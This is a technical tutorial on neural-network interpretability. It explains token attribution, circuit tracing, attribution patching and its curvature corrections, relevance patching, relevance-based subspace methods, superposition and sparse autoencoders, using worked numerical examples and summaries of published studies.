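Before attributing a language model's activations to words, a researcher has to choose a token position, because a direction has a separate value at every token. In most language models, only the chosen token and the ones before it can have contributed to that value.

Tokens are discrete, so gradient methods cannot change one slightly. They use the token's embedding instead, which can contain thousands of numbers. They calculate a score for each number and add up the scores. For example, if a token's embedding is (2, −1), the baseline is zero and the average gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the scores are 1 and −0.3, so the token gets 0.7. Adding the absolute values would give 1.3, and the tokens' scores would no longer satisfy completeness.

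Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. No token has this embedding, so the model never encountered it in training, and the same is true of most points on the path. Zeros also cause a numerical problem in models that rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the first attention block. Shrinking an embedding, even by 99%, then makes no difference to what that block receives. The block's input changes only very close to zero, where evenly spaced steps can miss the change. If they do, the scores would not add up to the change in h.

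An alternative is to replace each token with another real token. Using a neutral token, such as the one some models use for padding, measures what the word contributes compared with a blank. Using a specific alternative, such as "Louvre" for "Colosseum", measures only the effect of choosing one word over the other, but keeps the text natural. Deleting the token is less suitable because every later token then moves to a new position, which can change the activations by itself. Shapley values work well with real replacements because computing them only requires running the model on complete tokens, while integrated gradients still requires running it on points between two embeddings.

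### Tracing features to tokens in language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, avoids the problems with gradients by making the path from tokens to internal features linear. The method replaces the feedforward blocks with a transcoder, a model trained to produce the same outputs from a small number of active features. For each text, it also fixes how much each token attends to the others, and the factors that rescale the vectors, at the values the original model calculated for that text.

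A feature's activation before thresholding is then an exact sum of contributions from token embeddings, earlier features and error terms. The error terms cover whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and the method can't trace them back to earlier sources. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* calculates these contributions for other models.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continues it with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the answer. "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain. If one word causes the model to attend to another, the method attributes the effect entirely to the second word.

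The researchers tested the graphs by changing features and checking whether other features and the output responded as the graphs predicted. The results were "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations. With the transcoder in place of the feedforward blocks and its errors left uncorrected, the largest version for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model in only about half of cases. The corrected version for a single text matches the original model's output exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that it works in the same way.

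*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) uses a simpler method for linear probes. The probes use the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, to identify the relation between two things in a text, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. Because each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens and the probe is linear, the probe's score can be split exactly into one contribution per token.

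They compared these scores with gradient times activation and with the average attention to each token. Looking through examples, they found that their own scores were highest on words that express the relation, such as "crosses", more often than the other two measures were. But "bridge" also scored high, which suggested that the probe might partly rely on words that often appear alongside the relation without expressing it.

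To check this, they measured how characteristic each word was of the predicted relation in the probe's training examples. Across four models, this measure had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the attribution scores. Between 5% and 8% of the probe's errors closely followed these characteristic words. However, the criterion for a close match was strict, and nearly half of the positive scores fell on such words, so the error figures may underestimate the influence of word cues.

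The method also scores positions rather than words. By the middle layers, the vector at "bridge" already contains information from earlier words, and the method attributes all of it to "bridge".

Palit and colleagues used a transcoder to attribute a probe's score to internal features instead of tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, two first-layer features accounted for much of the toxicity probe's score. One responded to insults about intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs, so the probe seems to depend heavily on vocabulary. The most informative feature for a sentiment probe was active on both positive and negative reviews, so it may only have detected that the text was a review.

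They then removed the features that mattered to the probe but not to the next token. The average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted token never changed. For truthfulness in the same model, the score fell only from 41.9 to 29.8, and the token changed in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the equivalent features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. The attributions therefore identified features that affect the probe in some cases but not all. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also reports mixed results for probes that read sparse autoencoder features. Attribution scores predicted the effects of inserting features better than chance, but not the effects of removing them.

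Counting which tokens a feature is active on takes much less computation than any of these methods. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) did this for the top-ranked features in several models. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them got more than half of their total activation from 30 different tokens. A feature like this may be a word detector, whatever its label. But the token where a feature is active isn't necessarily the only cause of the activation. If our "New York" direction becomes active at the word "York", counting would attribute the activation entirely to "York", though it depends equally on "New".

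## How much does an internal direction contribute to the output?

To measure how much a direction contributes to the output, we can change the activation vector along that direction, run the remaining layers and see how the output changes. If a is the activation vector and v is the direction, we compute

new vector = a + (r − v · a)v

This intervention sets the activation's projection onto v to a value r and leaves its components perpendicular to v unchanged. The effect we measure depends on r.

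### Zero, mean and counterfactual values

Suppose a network scores how positive a film review is, and the score is 3 times the projection onto one direction. One review has a projection of 6, so its score is 18. The average projection over all reviews is 4. Changing "superb" to "decent" in this review lowers the projection to 5.

| Replacement value | New score | Change | What the change measures |
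|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −18 | Everything the direction adds to the score |
| Mean, 4 | 12 | −6 | What it adds beyond its contribution to a typical review |
| Value with "decent", 5 | 15 | −3 | What it adds because the review has "superb" and not "decent" |

Replacing a projection with its mean can put a network into states unlike those it normally produces, just as replacing it with zero can. Suppose the projection is 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and the output is its square. The output is then 1 for every input, so it doesn't matter which of the two values the projection has. Replacing the projection with its mean, 0, still lowers the output to 0. Replacing it with values from other inputs correctly shows no effect.

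Setting activations to their means instead of zero doesn't always change a study's conclusions. Li and Subramani (2026) disabled sets of components in five language models by setting their activations to zero in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, and they reached the same conclusions when they used means.

With counterfactual values, the researcher also has to decide which run to change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, start from a main prompt that produces the behavior and insert an activation from a reference prompt. Other researchers insert an activation from the main prompt into the reference run. For example, suppose s₁ and s₂ in the "New York" function from the previous section, max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1), are now the projections onto two directions, and both are 1 on the main prompt and 0 on the reference prompt. Replacing either projection in the main run with its reference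 value lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both directions look essential, but inserting either main-prompt value into the reference run leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter.

### Conductance

In the main run, replacing either projection alone lowers the output by 1, but replacing both at once also lowers it by 1, not 2. Effects measured one at a time are therefore not shares of the output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, a method that does produce shares.

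Conductance extends integrated gradients, which follows the output as the input moves in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value. The activations of the hidden units change along the way. At every small step, conductance credits a unit with the change in its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it. If F is the output, yⱼ is the unit's activation and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, then

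conductance of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ/dα) dα

If no connection bypasses the layer, then by the chain rule the products for all its units add up to the change in the output at each step, and the conductances add up to the total change. To compute the conductance of a direction v, we replace yⱼ with the projection onto v and use the gradient along v. The conductances of a full set of perpendicular directions also add up to the total change.

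Like integrated gradients, conductance still assigns credit to a unit whose effect has levelled off by the end of the path, whereas gradient times activation assigns it none.

Conductance and integrated gradients applied directly to the activations can give different scores. For example, suppose a layer has two units with activations x and x², the output is their product, and x goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients along the straight line between the activation vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives each unit a score of ½, but the network never produces most of the vectors on this line, such as (0.5, 0.5). Conductance integrates along the activations the network produces as x increases, such as (0.5, 0.25), and gives the first unit ∫x² dx = 1/3 and the second ∫2x² dx = 2/3.

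Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. For each of 100 images, they ablated the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with each filter's importance. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for the activation alone. They argue that the test favors gradient times activation because ablating a single filter is similar to taking a gradient.

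Conductance did better than gradient times activation at finding filters that identify a class. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell five classes apart using only the filters each method ranked highest. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation over four sets of classes. With 20 filters, the gap narrowed to 88% against 84%. Both results make sense if the two scores serve different purposes. Gradient times activation predicts the effect of removing one filter, while conductance also counts filters whose effect has already levelled off.

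Conductance took so much computation that the ablation study covered only 100 images, although Lundstrom and colleagues note that researchers later found a faster way to calculate it.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes a lot of compute because the network has to run again for every replacement. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing each one, all at once.

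Let M(a) be the output as a function of one activation vector, with everything else about the input fixed, and let δ be the change that patching makes to the vector. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M is the gradient at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. If δ is small, the later terms are much smaller than the first-order term, so

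effect of patching ≈ ∇M · δ

For a single direction, δ is (r − v · a)v, and the estimate becomes

(r − v · a) × (v · ∇M)

A direction's estimated contribution is the change in the activation's projection onto it times the sensitivity of the output M along it. Two forward passes record the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. If we replace the whole activation vector a with zeros, the estimate is −a · ∇M, which is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. This is why gradient times activation did so well in the Inception ablation test.

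Two functions of a single number a show what the estimate can miss. The first is M = a², with a changing from 1 to 3, and the second is M = max(0, a − 1), with a changing from 0 to 3.

| Method | a² from 1 to 3 | max(0, a − 1) from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 8 | 2 |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 0 |
| With the second-order term | 8 | 0 |
| Average gradient along the path, times the change | 8 | 2 |

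For a², the gradient at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order term adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and makes the estimate exact. For max(0, a − 1), the gradient and second derivative are both 0 at the starting point. The function is flat there, so no correction based on that point alone can capture the effect. Averaging the gradient along the path does capture it, because the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, which gives ⅔ × 3 = 2.

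Reversing the patch changes the error. If a goes from 3 to 0, the gradient of max(0, a − 1) at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is −3 and the true effect is −2. Attribution patching can therefore miss an effect when patching one way and overestimate it when patching the other way.

The choice of output measure can also make every estimate zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far patching moves the model's predictions from the original ones. The divergence is at its minimum of zero before patching, so all its gradients are zero there. Syed and colleagues instead used measures such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

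### How accurate are the estimates?

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching in a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They patched edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. The attribution patching estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, which activation patching measures.

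The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, and the researchers concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is weak evidence for that, because scatter alone can flatten a line of best fit. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so if the estimates and the true effects were equally spread out, a least-squares line would have a slope of 0.52 without any consistent doubling. The largest outliers are better evidence. When the researchers moved these activations gradually from one value to the other, the output curved away from the initial gradient, so the straight-line estimate was too large.

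Despite these errors, keeping the edges with the highest estimates recovered known groups of components better overall than an earlier search that used activation patching itself. Rough estimates may be enough to separate a few important edges from thousands that have almost no effect.

Kramár and colleagues suggest using attribution patching as a filter. A researcher ranks all the components by their estimated effect, then patches the top ones to measure their true effect. The researcher will catch components whose estimates are too high, but will never test one whose estimate is far too low. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these underestimates.

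One cause is saturation. Attention heads convert scores into weights between 0 and 1, and a weight near 0 or 1 barely changes when its score changes slightly. Its gradient is therefore close to zero, even if patching would change the score enough to move the weight from one extreme to the other. The same problem occurs with max(0, a − 1). To fix it, Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the computation. Doing this for all the heads takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

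The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which breaks the cancellation when the layer is on the indirect route. They then average the absolute values of the estimates.

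In tests on Pythia-12B, an open language model, both changes reduced the number of missed components, and the attention fix accounted for most of the improvement in the case the researchers plotted. They also patched random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. For a vector with 4,096 numbers, H has nearly 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. To get it, they calculate the gradient, take its dot product with δ and differentiate the result, which requires one more backward pass.

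Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. For a², the score is 4/4 = 1, which means the error could be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, correcting only the components with scores of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. They conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinearity further downstream, so fixing only the patched component is not enough. They didn't compare their method with the attention fix from Kramár and colleagues, which replaces one nonlinear step exactly and doesn't rely on curvature.

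Adding the second-order term can also make an estimate worse. For example, suppose M = 1 − e⁻ᵃ, which rises steeply and then levels off, and a changes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 0.95. The first-order estimate is 3 and the second-order term is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which is further from the true effect and has the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang therefore also tried splitting the change into several smaller steps, with a new gradient and correction at each. Three steps would give 0.75 in this example.

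One of their main tests was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Other prompts asked for facts, and there the researchers replaced a word with a random token. They report the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Average gradient, 10 steps |
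|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

The five-step correction works very well in GPT-2 and Llama, and it can change which components a researcher notices. In GPT-2, one attention head has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranks it 27th and the one-step correction ranks it 12th.

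The other results are harder to explain. Multiplying the average gradient along the path by the change should give the true effect if the steps are small enough. But on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35, so smaller steps didn't help. Either the output changes very sharply somewhere along these paths, or something other than curvature contributes to the measured error. The large errors that remain on the factual prompts could have the same causes. A researcher using such prompts would still need to patch the leading components directly.

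### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output backwards through the layers. Like attribution patching, relevance patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass treats attention weights and the factors that rescale each vector as constants.

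For activation functions, relevance patching uses a ratio in place of the slope. Many such functions have the form f(a) = a × g(a), and the method holds g(a) fixed, so the coefficient is f(a)/a. For example, we can write a² as a × a. At a = 1, the coefficient is 1, while the gradient, which attribution patching uses, is 2. Setting a to zero changes the output by −1, which relevance patching predicts correctly, while attribution patching predicts −2. Changing a from 1 to 3 increases the output by 8, but relevance patching predicts 2 and attribution patching predicts 4. The rule is exact for setting this activation to zero but not for other replacements, so we have to test how well it works in a real network.

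Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching and attribution patching with activation patching, using 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight language models. For the outputs of feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. Relevance patching also matched activation patching much better in the residual stream, where large activations and the nonlinear rescaling of each vector make attribution patching less accurate. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention blocks.

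A correlation shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but the estimates can still be the wrong size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A scaling error like this doesn't change how components rank, but it matters if a researcher wants to know how much one component contributes.

The result also comes from a single task. Li and Subramani compared relevance patching with a method that averages gradients along a path, on six tasks in five models. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The methods agreed on only 23% of the components that either one identified as important for a task. Since both methods are meant to approximate activation patching, at least one of them must often rank components poorly.

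### Directions chosen by their contribution

So far, we have measured the effect of a given direction. We can also search for directions that have a large effect. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) does this with principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), a version of PCA that maximizes a different quantity.

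For each input, let a be the activation vector and c the model's response, a vector that describes how the output depends on each unit. The response can be the gradient or the coefficients from relevance propagation. The total contribution of the layer is a · c, and the share that belongs to a direction v is

(v · a)(v · c)

The shares for a full set of perpendicular directions add up to a · c. PRCA looks for the direction with the largest average share. Writing E for the average over inputs, this share is

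E[(v · a)(v · c)] = vᵀE[acᵀ]v = ½ vᵀE[acᵀ + caᵀ]v

The last step makes the matrix symmetric without changing the value, because a number equals its own transpose. The expression now has the same form as the variance in PCA, with a different matrix in the middle, so by the same argument the best direction is the eigenvector of E[acᵀ + caᵀ] with the largest eigenvalue. If c were equal to a, this would be PCA without centering.

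In our two-unit example, the activation vectors are (3, 0), (3, 2), (−3, 0) and (−3, 2), and the output is 2 × second unit. The response is c = (0, 2) for every input, and the average activation vector is (0, 1), so the matrix has 4 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. PRCA picks (0, 1), the direction of the only unit that affects the output, whereas PCA picks (1, 0).

PRCA doesn't center the activations. When c is constant, the matrix depends on the activations only through their mean, so subtracting the mean would make every entry zero. As a result, PRCA finds directions that push the output the same way on most inputs rather than directions that explain why outputs differ. For example, suppose the output is first unit + 2 × second unit, so that c = (1, 2). The first unit accounts for 9/13 of the output's variance, but PRCA returns (0.23, 0.97), which gives that unit little weight.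 This is because the first unit adds 3 to the output for half the inputs and subtracts 3 for the other half, so its average contribution is zero.

This is less of a problem in the VGG16 image classifiers that Chormai and colleagues studied, because the activations they used are never negative. For each class, the researchers collected 10,000 activation vectors, kept only the top direction and traced its contribution back to the pixels. They then removed patches of the picture in order of relevance, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and recorded how quickly the score for the class fell. A lower value means that the explanation found the important patches sooner:

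| Directions kept | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Top PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| Top PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.30 | ±0.10 | ±0.42 |

PRCA clearly beats PCA on VGG16 and NFNet-F0, but on ResNet18 the difference is well within the error. On NFNet-F0, the top PCA direction does worse than a random one, which is further evidence that large activations can contribute little to the output. On VGG16, a single PRCA direction does better than the full activation vector. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the projection removes signals that count against the class and would otherwise hide some relevant patches.

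A single direction may combine several reasons for an answer. The researchers' extension, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides the layer into several perpendicular subspaces, each with many dimensions. It favors subspaces that contribute strongly on some pictures and prevents all the relevance from concentrating in one subspace. For a picture that VGG16 classifies as "basketball", four subspaces separately highlighted the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball.

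To test this, the researchers removed the most relevant patches for all four subspaces at once. On VGG16, the extension scored 2.81, compared with 3.20 for a version that used only the activations and 4.07 for random subspaces. On NFNet-F0, both versions scored 1.96, so adding the model's response made no difference.

### Active subspaces

Positive and negative contributions can't cancel if we square them first. The active subspace method does this with the output's sensitivity. Engineers use it to find the few combinations of inputs that control the result of a simulation, and it works in the same way on activations. It takes the eigenvectors of

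E[∇M ∇Mᵀ]

The eigenvalue for a direction v is the average of (v · ∇M)², the output's squared sensitivity along v. If the output is the first unit plus twice the second, the gradient is always (1, 2), so only the direction (0.45, 0.89) has a nonzero eigenvalue. If the gradient varies from input to input, more directions can have nonzero eigenvalues.

This method has the opposite weakness to PCA because it ignores how much the activations vary. It would return (0.45, 0.89) even if the first unit had the same activation on every input. We can include the variance by whitening the activations before calculating the gradient. The first unit has a standard deviation of 3, so we divide its activations by 3, and the output becomes three times as sensitive to the rescaled unit. The second unit has a standard deviation of 1, so its activations don't change. The gradient is now (3, 2), and the eigenvalue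 is 3² + 2² = 13, which equals the variance of the output. The direction in the whitened space is (0.83, 0.55), which gives more weight to the first unit because its activations vary more.

### The local interaction basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) apply a similar combination of whitening and gradients to every layer of a network. They first run PCA on a layer's activations, drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest. Then they calculate the gradients of every feature in the next layer with respect to the whitened directions over many inputs, and run PCA on these gradients without centering. They drop directions that have no effect on the next layer and scale the others by the size of their effect.

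The method starts at the output and works backwards, so each layer's directions depend on those already chosen for the layer after it. Considering only the next layer saves computation. The researchers also tried using gradients of the final layer and got similar results. They hoped the new directions would be easier to interpret and that each would affect only a few directions in the next layer.

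The method worked fairly well on small networks, including a transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. Across five trained copies of this transformer, the researchers found about 14 directions in the middle layer that seemed irrelevant to later layers when they used PCA, but only 3 when they used the new method. However, the new directions were not consistently easier to interpret than principal components.

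The new method's clearest success was on a small image classifier with six animal classes and four vehicle classes. In each layer, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several components. To test this interpretation, the researchers set the projection onto this direction to the average for the correct group, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the network relies on the direction to choose between animals and vehicles, but it isn't a way to improve the classifier because the intervention uses the right answer.

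The results on GPT-2 were disappointing. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues plotted, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance along the first four directions. Most of the other directions they examined had no clear meaning, and PCA produced very similar results. The new directions had slightly sparser connections than the principal components in some layers, but most of the connections were still too dense to interpret.

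The researchers calculated the GPT-2 gradients from only 500 text sequences. On a much smaller language model, where they could use more data, the connections between the new directions were consistently sparser than those between principal components. Even so, they doubt that a similar improvement would make GPT-2 interpretable. They suspect the problem is that the method, like PCA, assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a layer has more features than dimensions, there are too few perpendicular directions for each feature to have its own, however we weigh variance against effect.

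## What happens when a network stores more features than it has dimensions?

A language model probably needs far more features than its layers have dimensions, since every well-known person, place and programming language could have its own feature. These features can fit only if their directions overlap.

### Polysemantic units

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models seem to have few neurons that match a single clean feature. But a polysemantic unit doesn't prove that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

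Suppose a layer with two units represents "French" along (0.8, 0.6) and "legal" along (−0.6, 0.8). The second unit is polysemantic, because its activation is 0.6 for a French text and 0.8 for a legal one. But there are only two feature directions and they are perpendicular, so a change of basis separates the features. If we project onto these directions, the French text scores 1 and 0 and the legal text scores 0 and 1. PCA would find this basis if the features were uncorrelated and had different variances.

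A unit can also seem polysemantic because we are looking for the wrong features. For example, a network can multiply x and y by computing (x + y)² − (x − y)² and dividing by 4. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find a unit that responds to both, even though it represents a single feature, their sum.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, and no change of basis will give each feature its own axis.

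### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose the layer represents three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

- "French": (1, 0)
- "Legal": (−0.5, 0.87)
- "Poetry": (−0.5, −0.87)

The features' strengths are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The first unit's variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the second's is 0 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. Their covariance is 0 − 0.43 + 0.43 = 0. The covariance matrix is therefore 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the variance is 1.5 in every direction. Every direction satisfies PCA's equation Cv = λv, which means PCA can't single out one pair of axes.

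PCA can also return only two components for the three features. Suppose it returns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Along (1, 0), two thirds of the variance comes from "French" and a sixth each from "legal" and "poetry". Along (0, 1), half comes from "legal" and half from "poetry". No direction in this plane gets more than two thirds of its variance from one feature.

The activation vector leaves out some information altogether. The three directions add up to zero, so a text with all three features at strength 1 has the same vector as a text with none of them.

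However, the layer works well if texts rarely contain more than one of the features. A text whose only feature is "legal", at strength 2, has the activation vector (−1, 1.73). Its projections onto the three directions are −1 for "French", 2 for "legal" and −1 for "poetry". Replacing negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, gives the correct strengths of 0, 2 and 0. If a text contains both "French" and "legal" at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same procedure finds the right features but at half their strength.

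The overlap can be much smaller in a large model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A large model could therefore store a great many features with little interference between any two.

### When does superposition pay?

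Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces this arrangement. They generated lists of features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress each list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

rebuilt features = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, b is a list of constants, and each column of W is the direction for one feature. The training error weighted some features more than others.

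We can work out the smallest case by hand. Two equally important features have to share one number, and each is present in a fraction p of inputs. If the network keeps one feature and always guesses the mean for the other, its average squared error is the variance of the feature it dropped:

p/3 − p²/4

The network could instead store the features in opposite directions, as 1 and −1. It then perfectly rebuilds any input with only one feature. If both are present, they partly cancel, and each feature's error equals the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the total error is 2 × p²/6, or p²/3.

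| How often each feature is present | Error if the network keeps one | Error if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both features is better when each is present in less than 4/7 of inputs. The trained networks also switched abruptly between the two arrangements as features became sparser, meaning absent from more inputs.

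Networks with two dimensions were trained to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as PCA might. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the networks stored four of them in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. For three equally important, equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the triangle in our example.

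The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is essential to superposition. Without it, if two features share a dimension, with one stored as +1 and the other as −1, the network rebuilds a negative amount of one whenever the other is present. A linear network therefore never gains from superposition, and in the experiments it kept only the most important features, however sparse they were.

A network can merge correlated features. If two features always occur together and there is room for only one direction, the network stores their sum, which is their principal component, and drops their difference. In an experiment with three such pairs in two dimensions, each of the six features had its own direction when each pair was present in up to about 5% of inputs. As the pairs became more common, the network replaced them with their principal components, one pair at a time.

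In a larger network with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the two sets of directions overlapped. Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA might therefore be justified on a narrow set of inputs whose features tend to occur together. All these results come from tiny networks with invented features, and the researchers say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

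### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder uses the assumption that few features are present at once to undo superposition. It is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of another network, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives its standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

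z = max(0, Ax + b)

rebuilt x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

Training sets the matrix A, the constants b and c, and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary and each direction in it a feature, although whether it matches one of the network's own internal features is an open question. In the version that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes, training minimizes the average of

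squared length of (x − rebuilt x) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes the total strength. Researchers usually keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

Two ways to rebuild our legal text, (−1, 1.73), show what the penalty adds:

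| Dictionary | Strengths | Active features | Total strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three feature directions | 2 along "legal" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and their opposites | 1 along (−1, 0) and 1.73 along (0, 1) | 2 | 2.73 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the vector perfectly, and PCA can't be used to choose between them because the variance is equal in every direction. The penalty is lower for the feature directions, and rotating the perpendicular axes doesn't change that because they can never line up with all three features at once. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as creating competition between features, since each must reduce the error by enough to offset what it adds to the penalty.

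The method depends on the features being sparse. For example, if a text contains "French" at strength 2 and the other two features at strength 1 each, its activation vector is (1, 0). The sparsest explanation of that vector is "French" alone at strength 1, which is wrong.

The penalty also makes every strength slightly too small. For our legal text, the autoencoder minimizes (2 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. TopK, a popular alternative, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths, such as 64, for each activation vector. This avoids the shrinkage but removes any preference between two solutions that both stay within the limit.

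### Attribution to overlapping features

Once we have the strengths, we can apply the methods from earlier sections to them. The gradient of a feature's strength with respect to the input shows which tokens activated it. To get each feature's contribution to the output, we have to multiply its strength, not the projection, by the output's sensitivity along the feature's direction.

Suppose a text contains "French" and "legal", each at strength 1, so its activation vector is (0.5, 0.87). The output is twice the first unit's value, so it equals 1. The output's sensitivity is 2 along "French" and −1 along both "legal" and "poetry".

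| Feature | Strength | Contribution from strength | Projection | Contribution from projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Legal | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Poetry | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | | 1.5 |

The contributions calculated from feature strengths add up to the output. Using projections instead counts the overlap between directions more than once, and it assigns an effect to "poetry" even though the text contains no poetry. In a real network, the sum also needs an unlabeled term for the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

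### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, the study that traced the acronym "DAG" back to its words, extends this calculation to a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from one feature to another is

activation of the source × weight between source and target

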